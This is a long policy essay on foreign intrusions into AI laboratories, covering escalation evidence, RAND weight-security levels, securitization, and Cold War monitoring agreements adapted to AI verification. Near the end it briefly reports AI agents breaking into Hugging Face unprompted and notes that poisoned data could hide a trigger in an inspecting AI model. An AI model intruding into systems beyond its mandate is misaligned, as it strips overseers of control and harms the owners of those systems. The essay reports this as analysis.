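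Severity scores measure what the hackers did, so a low score isn't direct evidence that the victim showed restraint. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) criticizes researchers for using counts or severity as proxies for escalation and proposes explicit rules for measuring it. Still, Schneider's 2018 review of public data found no sign that cyber operations led to escalation. After a destructive attack by Iranian hackers in 2022, Albania's government considered asking for help under NATO's collective defense clause but settled for expelling Iranian diplomats.

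A simple calculation shows how much reassurance this record can offer. About 264 of the incidents in the dataset were espionage. Suppose that none of them led to a military response, and that each had the same independent chance $q$ of doing so. The largest value of $q$ that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-q)^{264} = 0.05,$$

which makes $q$ about 1.1%. In the first section's example, defenders found ten harmless intruders a year in foreign AI laboratories. If each had a 1.1% chance of provoking a military response, there would be one about every nine years. The true rate could be far lower, but the clean record alone can't rule this one out. For an average spying case 1.1% is probably much too high, and for an intruder in a laboratory the dataset has little to offer, because so few past targets were comparable.

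The dataset also leaves out incidents that nobody made public, which biases it in both directions. A military strike is hard to hide, so most of the missing incidents probably involved no military response, and including them would make military escalation look even rarer. But as Buchanan argued, outsiders can easily miss secret retaliation by hacking. The record is therefore better evidence that spying rarely leads to war than that it rarely leads to more hacking.

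Victims made concessions in only 2.8% of the incidents, or about 12 of them. Most of the intruders were spying and presumably demanded nothing, so the figure is weak evidence against the hope behind MAIM that sabotage would persuade a rival to give up its project.

### Why hacking has rarely led to force

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan say they think the restraint has causes that are likely to last. They argue that secrecy and deniability give governments breathing room, which gives calmer people a chance to prevail. Like Lindsay, they think leaders hesitate to use access for an attack because they would lose the intelligence it provides. Other researchers point out that most cyberattacks do too little damage to be worth a war.

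Secrecy could also help if an intruder were found at an AI laboratory. If only the company and a few officials knew, the government could respond quietly or wait without looking weak. This would be harder if staff leaked the news or the company had to tell investors.

The argument about limited damage is less reliable for a laboratory, because officials might believe that even minor damage had enormous consequences. An intrusion that delayed a power company's work by a day would be a nuisance, but a government that thought it was in the last weeks of a race might see a day's delay to a training run as the start of a defeat.

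The Lonergans make an exception for a narrow set of conditions, chiefly cyber threats to nuclear command systems, where they think hacking might cause inadvertent escalation because military forces depend on digital systems and a mistake could have severe consequences. An AI laboratory would fit this exception if governments believed their security depended on its next model. For now, most of the laboratories' work is commercial, so the usual pattern of restraint seems a better guide than this exception.

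Skeptics of cyber escalation and those who worry about it disagree less than they seem to. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the skeptics' explanation of why hacking hasn't yet led to conventional war as accurate, but it also lists factors that could amplify a conflict. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* describes how a crisis could set off feedback loops in which each response provokes another and leaves leaders with fewer choices. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the peacetime pattern would hold in such a crisis, which data on peacetime incidents cannot settle.

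### A study of intruders in AI laboratories

Researchers could test the question more directly with a war game like the nuclear one. Each team would play the cabinet of a country whose leading laboratory has found a foreign intruder in its network ten days before its largest training run is due to finish. The intruder has read files and changed nothing, as far as anyone can tell.

In a randomly chosen half of the games, the intruder's foothold would be in the laboratory's mail system, and in the other half it would be in the software that controls the run. Separately, advisers would tell a randomly chosen half of the teams that a country that lost the race could catch up within a few years, and tell the rest that it never could. If the arithmetic in earlier sections is right, teams facing a recoverable loss would do no more than expel an intruder found in the mail system, while teams facing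 a permanent loss might retaliate wherever the intruder was.

Before discussing the case, each player would privately estimate the chance that the intruder was preparing sabotage. The team would then choose from a list of responses, such as expelling the intruder, pausing the run, protesting, hacking the rival's laboratories or bombing a data center. This would measure the players' interpretation of the intrusion separately from their willingness to act on it. If teams whose players thought sabotage unlikely still chose to retaliate, better evidence about intruders' purposes would do less to prevent escalation than many people hope.

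Such a game would need a lot of teams. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of teams that retaliate in the two conditions under comparison. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of teams in each condition has to be about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

If high stakes raised the share of teams that retaliated from 10% to 30%, the organizers would need 59 teams in each condition to detect the difference, or 118 in all, which is close to the size of the nuclear game. Detecting an increase from 5% to 15% would take 276 teams in all. Testing whether high stakes made the intruder's location matter less would take even more. A survey of several thousand people could test more variations cheaply, but it would leave out the group discussion in which colleagues sometimes overrule a player who wants to attack.

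This version would measure how players respond to an ambiguous intruder, but it couldn't measure how often they were wrong, because the intruder would have no real purpose. To measure that, the organizers would need a second set of teams to play the rival, some with secret instructions to spy and others to prepare sabotage. The defenders would see only the traces these teams left. The organizers could then count how often defenders mistook a spy for a saboteur and how often they made the opposite mistake.

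The players should include laboratory engineers and former officials, and some should be Chinese, since American players can't show how Beijing would respond. No game can make players feel that their country might really lose. The organizers could roughly gauge how much this matters by running another version based on Volt Typhoon, with the names changed. They could then compare the players' choices with the US government's response, which was to expel the hackers and publicize the intrusions. If the players retaliated much more often than the government did, that would be a reason to discount their aggression in the laboratory game too.

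## How laboratories and governments have responded to fear of foreign intrusion

Laboratories and governments have responded to the possibility of intruders mostly with measures that make AI models harder to steal. Some of these measures also make it harder for a rival to learn about the models by legitimate means.

### What securitization means

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization starts with a "securitizing move", in which someone with influence claims that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a state, and that the danger justifies breaking the normal rules. The move succeeds only if the people whose support matters accept the claim.

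The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Foreign spies may well be trying to get into AI laboratories, but treating them as a danger to national survival is still a choice. Buzan and his colleagues generally thought such choices unfortunate because they take a subject out of ordinary political debate.

Evidence that the theory fits would include claims about survival, signs that people accept those claims, and measures that the normal rules wouldn't allow. Ordinary security measures such as locked doors are weak evidence, since banks use them too.

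### RAND's security levels and where the laboratories stand

The usual measure of a laboratory's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024). They interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. They then estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five levels of security to match five classes of attacker.

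| Level | What it should usually stop | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
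| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | The strongest states, when they badly want the model |

At level 3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult, and the laboratory watches for disloyal employees. Level 4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave it. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the whole model would then take

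$$\frac{2000}{10} = 200 \text{ days},$$

even if the thief had the entire allowance. By that time the laboratory might have found the thief or replaced the model.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

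Anthropic complained that RAND hadn't seen its systems. But as Faisal points out, the company's own risk report in August described sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer was secure enough against them. Anthropic therefore seems to dispute RAND's method more than its conclusion. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. All of these assessments are matters of judgment, because Nevo and colleagues didn't design the levels as a compliance standard.

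The scale also covers only the theft of weights. Nevo and colleagues deliberately excluded data poisoning and other attacks that would damage or disable a model, so a laboratory could score well and still be easy to sabotage. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that circulated in the White House and warned that relatively cheap attacks could disable the top data centers for months. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote it, feared that dozens of sites could never be upgraded to the security they needed.

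People with far fewer resources than a state got into both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI using an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (October 2026) that friendly hackers had reached Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' products.

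### What laboratories have done

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes these details from a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI has also divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

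Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA.

Several laboratories had earlier published policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models. Nevo and colleagues noted in 2024 that these policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not give concrete security plans. Anthropic's admission in August suggests that the hardest part, keeping out states, had still not been done two years later.

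On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A six-week delay is expensive in this industry, so the company presumably takes the risks seriously, but outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to fear of theft.

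### What governments have done

The NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese developers of distillation in a September 2026 advisory. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic made similar accusations against seven China-based laboratories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies, but its accusations may still be true.

Intelligence agencies don't usually warn about practices like distillation. A customer who asks a public model a great many questions hasn't broken into anything, and the developer would normally complain of a terms of service violation. Nevo and colleagues had already included distillation among their 38 methods of theft, but the advisory turned what could have been a commercial dispute into a matter of national security, which comes close to a securitizing move.

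The government has handled insiders more conventionally, through public prosecution rather than emergency measures. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. Such files would also be useful to a saboteur, although prosecutors did not accuse Ding of sabotage.

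In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of a new model, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* reported. That request was tied to a cybersecurity review, so the administration may have been worried about what customers could do with the model rather than about spies.

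The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travelers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their models, so a foreign spy has more reason to look for plans and unreleased work than for finished models.

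Securitization fits part of this record. Officials and executives often describe foreign spying as a grave danger, and some people have accepted extraordinary measures because of it, at least if the reports about confiscated passports are right. But most of the laboratories' precautions would look normal at a defense contractor. And if the American government fully accepted that model theft threatened the nation's survival, it would probably have forced the laboratories to do more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

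### How secrecy could lead to more spying

These responses could worsen the problem they address. A laboratory that fears intruders shares less information, so a rival government learns less from open sources and breaks in to find out the rest. The laboratory discovers some of these intrusions and becomes more fearful.

| Step | Public evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fear leads to secrecy | Strong: closed buildings, vetting and, reportedly, travel limits | How much is due to foreign spies rather than commercial rivals |
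| Secrecy hides the project | Partial: laboratories keep some strong models from outside testers or the public | Proof that fear of espionage was the reason |
| Rivals rely more on intrusion | Little: the CIA has said it is widening its espionage against China | Any sign that secrecy caused this |
| Discoveries increase the fear | Some: known cases have led to more precautions | Publicly confirmed foreign intruders in a training cluster |

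The evidence for the second step is easy to overstate. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Later that month, Kelly reported that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Anthropic also has a stronger internal model that it has no current plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This leaves a foreign government knowing less, but a company might hold back a model because it is dangerous, unfinished or expensive to run.

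Secrecy also can't fully hide a project, because a data center is visible in satellite images even when entry to it is restricted. Secrecy mostly conceals a laboratory's ideas, plans and test results, which unfortunately are what a government would most want from an intrusion.

The third step is the weakest. Governments spied on technology companies long before AI laboratories began concealing their facilities, and they might spy just as much on open laboratories. A rival could also respond to secrecy by recruiting an employee, which would alarm the laboratory too but wouldn't enable the rival to ruin a training run from abroad.

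Most of the publicly known break-ins at AI companies did not involve a foreign state. Friendly researchers carried out two of those described above, and OpenAI's own agents carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. However, Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have put state espionage on Silicon Valley's agenda. Such cases can increase fear no matter who is responsible, because each one shows what a state could have done.

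Even if all four steps occur, fear need not grow without limit. Suppose that each step passes on a certain fraction of any increase in the one before it, and call the product of the four fractions $g$. An initial scare of size 1 then leads to a second of size $g$, a third of size $g^2$ and so on. If $g$ is below 1, the total is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}.$$

If each step passes on 80%, $g$ is about 0.41 and the feedback makes the original scare about 70% larger before it dies out. If each step amplifies the one before it by 10%, $g$ is about 1.46 and fear keeps growing until something else stops it. If secrecy led to only a little more intrusion, so that the third step passed on 10% while the others passed on everything, the scare would grow by just 11%. Nobody has measured these fractions, but the result depends heavily on the third step, for which evidence is missing.

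A laboratory can protect some things without feeding this cycle. Weights are files, so it can lock them up and still publish the model's size and test results. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that the techniques behind a model are harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to give one away. To protect these ideas, a laboratory has to limit what its staff say and publish, so guarding ideas is more likely to feed the cycle than guarding weights.

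### What the precautions cost

Suspicion falls mostly on innocent people. Consider a hypothetical laboratory with 5,000 employees, five of whom are foreign spies. If screening flagged 80% of the spies and 2% of everyone else, it would flag four spies and about 100 other people, so only about 4% of those flagged would be spies. If investigators also treat Chinese birth or family as a warning sign, most of the innocent people they suspect may be Chinese.

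The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. The government did more harm to American security in the 1950s, when it accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and eventually let him leave for China, where he helped build the country's missile program. A laboratory that drives away a good researcher may likewise send a rival the ideas it was trying to protect.

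The precautions also give governments more influence over laboratories. Rosen wants companies to have access to classified threat assessments and official expertise. This would probably help them, but a company that relies on the government's help may find it harder to refuse its requests. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department in 2025, according to The Decoder. Chinese intelligence officers may see former spies on the staff, generals on the board and military contracts as signs that a laboratory is part of the American state, and therefore a fair target.

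Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check laboratories' claims. The Office of Rep. Casar complained to Anthropic that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances about three incidents involving its models while it withheld the logs. Logs can contain real secrets, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them. But citing security is also convenient for a company that has made a mistake, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the security concern is real.

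These measures can concentrate power. Level 3 already requires a laboratory to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. If the laboratory also keeps its best model for internal use, a small group of executives and perhaps a few officials may be the only people who know what the model can do. Level 5 would be so demanding that smaller developers might have to give up frontier work or join a larger company. Weak security would not distribute power fairly either, because the model would go to the most skilled thieves, who would answer to even fewer people.

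### Whether strong security would calm a rivalry

The argument for strong security is that it makes both theft and sabotage less likely to succeed. A government that trusts its laboratory's defenses can safely wait when it finds an intruder, much as Britain could wait when the sea protected it. Supporters of MAIM would object that strong security also weakens the threat of sabotage, which depends on laboratories being vulnerable.

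Strong security could make each remaining intruder seem more dangerous. Suppose that a laboratory finds nine spies and one saboteur in a typical year. After it improves its security, most spies turn to satellites and human sources, but a saboteur has fewer alternatives. The laboratory now finds one spy a year and one saboteur every two years. The chance that any given intruder is a saboteur has risen from 10% to 33%, so its government has more reason to be alarmed by each one. But with only one spy a year to mistake for a saboteur, instead of nine, the government would probably make fewer mistakes in total, even if it were more likely to act on each discovery.

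Some of RAND's measures could also help investigators work out what an intruder wants. Level 3 includes honeypots, which are decoys meant only to attract intruders. A laboratory could set up a fake page of test results and a fake control panel for a training run, and see which one the intruder uses. The choice could mislead investigators, because a clever saboteur might avoid the control panel and a spy might open it out of curiosity, but it would still be better evidence than the back door and mapped network in the earlier example.

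The transition may be the most dangerous period, because a rival that expects a laboratory to become much more secure in two years has a reason to steal what it can, or establish footholds, before then. It could also be slow, because better security means isolating systems and restricting staff access, which Rosen says could hold back development. If Harris is right that many data centers can't be upgraded, some laboratories will remain exposed until they build new data centers.

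Strong protection for the weights and for the systems that control training seems likely to reduce the danger, as long as laboratories don't hide everything else. A rival that can't see a project may assume the worst about it, however well the laboratory guards the weights. Anthropic has said publicly that it won't start pretraining its next model before January, but a Chinese official who doubts this can't check it from satellite images.

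## The Cold War record of agreed non-interference with monitoring

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officials worried about missiles they couldn't see, much as officials now worry about foreign AI projects. The two governments quarreled over monitoring for much of the 1950s. Satellite images eventually eased much of that worry, and in 1972 the governments promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring.

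### How spying from above became acceptable

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", a plan for each country to photograph the other's military sites from the air. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected it as an "espionage plot". Sislin and Caddell (2017), in *From U-2 to CORONA*, think he was partly trying to hide how weak Soviet forces were. Soviet leaders also saw aerial photography as preparation for an attack, because they remembered June 1941, when German planes photographed their targets before devastating the Soviet air force.

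In May 1956, six American reconnaissance bombers crossed the North Pole side by side and entered Soviet airspace in daylight. A Soviet radar operator could not tell whether they carried cameras or nuclear bombs. An AI laboratory that finds a rival's foothold in its training cluster faces much the same problem, because it may be unable to tell whether the foothold is for monitoring or sabotage.

The U-2, a spy plane built to fly above Soviet defenses, began its flights that July. Soviet radar tracked it from the start, and on May 1, 1960, a missile shot one down. At the failed Paris summit later that month, French President de Gaulle said that Soviet satellites crossed his country every day without his permission. Khrushchev replied that he cared only about a craft "with a man in it".

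He could hardly have objected to satellites in principle, because the Soviet Union had launched the first one, Sputnik, in 1957 without asking the countries it flew over. In August 1960 the American satellite CORONA sent back its first photographs of Soviet territory, and Moscow did not protest.

Soviet leaders accepted reconnaissance satellites in private before they did so in public. In July 1963 Khrushchev told a Belgian statesman that he assumed each superpower was photographing the other, but two months later his ambassador to the United Nations was still seeking a ban on spying from space. American officials disagreed about how hard to press for acceptance. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* sets out a policy of seeking acceptance of space reconnaissance as legitimate. According to the CIA's *Meeting on Disclosure of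 U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance Programs and Capabilities*, however, the agency preferred the existing tacit acceptance to an official disclosure that might provoke Moscow.

Sislin and Caddell conclude that both governments tolerated satellites because they expected to gain more from open access to space than they would lose. Even so, they did not reach a written agreement until almost 12 years after the first CORONA photographs.

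### The three rules of 1972

In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Krepon, an American arms control analyst, describes them as the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement provide this protection in almost the same words.

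Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972; full text reproduced by FAS), each country was to use its own national technical means (remote monitoring tools such as satellites) to check the other's compliance, in a manner consistent with international law. Neither could interfere with this monitoring or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded it. They didn't have to change their existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

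The agreements did not define national technical means. The United States did not officially admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978, so the agreements covered satellites it had not yet acknowledged. The two sides could discuss ambiguous cases in private through a Standing Consultative Commission, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

The negotiators also chose limits that each side could check by satellite. The Interim Agreement restricted silos and submarines but not warheads, which satellites couldn't count.

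### How the rules fared

Each side soon accused the other of concealment. The Soviets complained about shelters that the Americans had put over missile silos during construction. The Americans complained that the Soviets had begun in the 1970s to encrypt more of their telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Anyone who intercepted unencrypted telemetry could estimate how much the missile could carry. Encryption could hide a violation, but a country also has ordinary reasons to keep its missiles' performance secret.

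SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with both complaints. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) includes an understanding that bans shelters over silos if they impede verification. Another allows each side to encrypt telemetry unless doing so "impedes verification" of the treaty.

SALT II left open who would decide when encryption impeded verification. The Soviets asked which signals the Americans needed, but the Americans didn't want to reveal which ones they could pick up. The United States never ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration later accused the Soviets of breaking its rule on encryption. The START treaty of 1991 replaced this rule with a much simpler one that banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required each side to hand over recordings of its test flights.

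In 1983, satellites also detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989.

START added data exchanges and on-site inspections to satellite monitoring. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. It was the first treaty to let inspectors directly count the warheads on a missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The host could cover the warheads first, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. By March 2022 the two countries had completed 328 inspections and exchanged data 23,369 times, according to McFaul's *The Tragic End of the New START Treaty*.

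The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, revived Eisenhower's proposal. It allowed more than 30 countries to fly unarmed planes over one another's territory. The host could inspect the plane and its cameras beforehand, send its own people on the flight and get copies of the pictures. These rules largely solved the radar operator's problem of 1956, because the host knew what the plane was carrying. Members made more than 1,500 flights. The United States left in 2020, after accusing Russia of restricting flights over some areas, and Russia left the following year.

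New START inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired in February 2026. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* lists the promise not to interfere with national technical means among the losses. No nuclear arms treaty between the two countries now protects their satellites from interference.

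FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes restoring the promise not to interfere with monitoring and having each side expose its missiles and bombers to the other's satellites in agreed ways, without sending inspectors. So far the politics are unpromising. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents pledged to talk about nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. China was not a party to any of the earlier monitoring agreements, so the United States and China would start without an established practice of non-interference.

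### Why governments tolerated satellites

Satellites were easier to accept than spy planes or hackers because they observed without touching anything, couldn't destroy their targets, and were used to count objects that were hard to hide.

An intruder has to enter a laboratory's network to observe it and could then do damage, as the bombers of 1956 could have. Satellite images of a data center and outside measurements of its power use avoid both problems.

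Large data centers are about as hard to hide as missile silos. But a data center has many uses, unlike a silo, and satellite images can't show what it is being used for. They also reveal nothing about algorithms. Khrushchev pointed out a similar weakness in 1962, when he told the American ambassador that satellite photographs could show a factory but not what it produced.

The Cold War record was also messier than it looks in hindsight. American officials seem to have overestimated what satellites could verify by the early 1970s, according to The Space Review, though the people who built and operated them knew better. The Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024) summarizes research by the historian Aaron Bateman, who found that the Pentagon also used satellites to seek a military advantage, which spurred the development of anti-satellite weapons. Each side tolerated being photographed,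 even though the pictures helped the other choose its targets, partly because its submarine-based missiles would survive an attack.

### Proposals for monitoring AI by agreement

Researchers have begun to adapt this record to AI. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described ten ways to verify an AI agreement, in three groups. National technical means, such as satellite images and energy monitoring, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Methods in the second group, such as inspections, need its permission, and those in the third need special features in the chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed several layers of verification that would work largely independently, so that one layer might still detect cheating that another missed. Some of these layers depend on people, including whistleblowers.

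The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published the same year includes national technical means but could not rely on them alone. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the smallest data centers that satellites can reliably detect hold about 10,000 of these chips. To monitor clusters between these two sizes, governments would need chip records, informants and inspectors.

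Satellites are much more useful for comparing the largest sites. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This estimate, made without breaking into Huawei, should be fairly reassuring to an American official who feared that China was about to take the lead.

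The comparison depends on knowing which chips a site contains. Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's, so the same power produces less computation at Horinger than in Tennessee. If Huawei secretly installed better chips, an estimate of the site's computation based on power alone would be too low.

Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT II counted every launcher of a given type as holding a multiple-warhead missile if either side had ever tested a launcher of that type with one. Governments could similarly agree to count every AI data center above a certain size as a training site unless its owner proved otherwise. This rule would be easy to check but expensive for companies that run large data centers only to serve customers.

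Owners would therefore want a way to prove that a site was harmless. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tanker planes visible features showing that they couldn't serve as heavy bombers. A company could similarly build a data center with connections between its chips too slow for efficient large-scale training. But satellites couldn't see those connections, so inspectors would have to check them and make sure nobody upgraded them later.

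Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems do some of the inspecting. An AI could examine a laboratory's code and commands on site and report only whether it found a violation. Like the covers on warheads under New START, this would allow the agreed check without revealing secrets.

But each government would have to trust the inspecting AI. A laboratory would be foolish to run a rival's model next to its own training code, because the model could steal secrets or sabotage the work. Experiments with poisoned training data suggest that even a model both sides had examined might contain a hidden trigger. Good intentions wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. The inspecting AI would need to run on a sealed computer that could read copies of the laboratory's files but not change the originals, and could send out only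 the AI's verdict.

Agreed monitoring could also provide some of the visibility that Barnett and Scher think a balance based on threats of sabotage would need. But a government that expected its rival to use the information for sabotage would have little reason to agree to the monitoring.

### What a non-interference clause for AI could permit and forbid

The 1972 rules would need some changes before they could apply to AI, most importantly a definition of "national technical means". Leaving the term vague suited two governments that wanted to keep their satellites secret, but in an AI agreement one government might take it to include hacking. The requirement to respect international law wouldn't clearly rule that out, because lawyers disagree about how the law applies to spying through networks. A clause listing the protected methods would be safer.

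| Activity | Under the clause | Closest Cold War precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing a data center or measuring its heat from orbit | Permitted | Photographing silos |
| Reading agreed power meters | Permitted | Sharing telemetry recordings |
| Blinding a satellite or tampering with a meter | Forbidden | Interfering with national technical means |
| Covering cooling equipment in order to hide it | Forbidden | Putting shelters over silos |
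| Encrypting model weights and network traffic | Permitted | None; START banned most encryption of telemetry |
| Entering the systems that control a training run | Forbidden | Flying a U-2 over Soviet territory |
| Finding and expelling an intruder | Permitted | Shooting down a U-2 |

The clause would differ most from the Cold War rules in how it treats encryption. The Soviets could share a missile's telemetry, which was useful for verification, without handing over the missile, but a laboratory that stopped encrypting its data might give away the model itself. The clause should therefore let laboratories encrypt what they like and name the few measurements they must share, such as monthly power use. Naming them in advance would help avoid a dispute like the one over SALT II.

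The rule against concealment would also need some tolerance for ordinary business. Companies put roofs on buildings, generate their own power and move chips between sites for reasons that have nothing to do with hiding from satellites. A body like the Standing Consultative Commission could ask about a new roof before anyone decided that it was a violation. (It could ask about an unexplained intrusion too, though the answer would be harder to check.)

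A laboratory's office systems are the hardest case. Governments are unlikely to stop reading foreign executives' messages, and a ban that everyone immediately broke would discredit the rest of the agreement. The agreement might do better to forbid entry only to the systems that control training and not mention the others, much as both superpowers tolerated satellites for years without approving of them.

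The running example gives some idea of what this narrower ban could achieve. Suppose that a country's laboratories find 100 intruders, of whom 10 are preparing sabotage and 90 are spying. As before, 60% of the saboteurs and 20% of the spies can reach the systems that control training. That makes 6 saboteurs and 18 spies. If the ban kept three quarters of those spies out, only 4.5 would remain on average, and the chance that an intruder found there was a saboteur would be

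$$\frac{6}{6 + 4.5} \approx 0.57,$$

up from 25%. As with stronger security, each discovery would be more alarming, but there would be fewer spies to mistake for saboteurs. The saboteurs, of course, would ignore the ban.

Satellites can't show whether a government has obeyed such a ban, so the victim has to detect the intrusion and work out who was responsible. The ban would be easier to keep if each government could learn most of what it wanted to know by the permitted methods, because it would have less to gain by breaking in.

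### Hidden projects, better algorithms and the choice of targets

A state could try to avoid monitoring by keeping its project small or spreading it over many sites. Suppose that a frontier training run takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and that an H100 chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. A hidden site at the detection limit of about 10,000 chips would need

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^8 \text{ seconds},$$

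or about four years. Ten such sites working together could finish in about five months, if the distance between them didn't slow the work. But if each had a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be only about 35%. The state would also have to get hold of 100,000 chips without leaving a trail in trade records.

That trail may be hard to follow, because Epoch AI's count leaves 4.5 million of the world's frontier chips without a known owner. Most of these probably have innocent owners, but 100,000 chips would be only about 2% of them.

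Better algorithms weaken the monitoring further. If they cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years the single hidden site could match today's frontier model in about five months instead of four years. A visible laboratory with a hundred times as many chips would benefit from the same algorithms and would have moved far ahead by then, so the hidden project would still be behind. That should reassure a government worried about its relative position, but not one that fears a particular capability, such as an AI that can rapidly improve itself, because reaching that capability late could still be dangerous. An agreement meant to keep hidden projects from reaching such a capability would have to keep lowering its limits, and satellites would become less useful each time.

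The pictures could also help someone plan an attack. A close-up of a data center may show which substation supplies it and where its cooling equipment stands, and unlike a missile submarine, a data center can't move. But companies announce their largest sites, and anyone can buy satellite images of them, so an agreement to permit such images would give a capable state very little new information.

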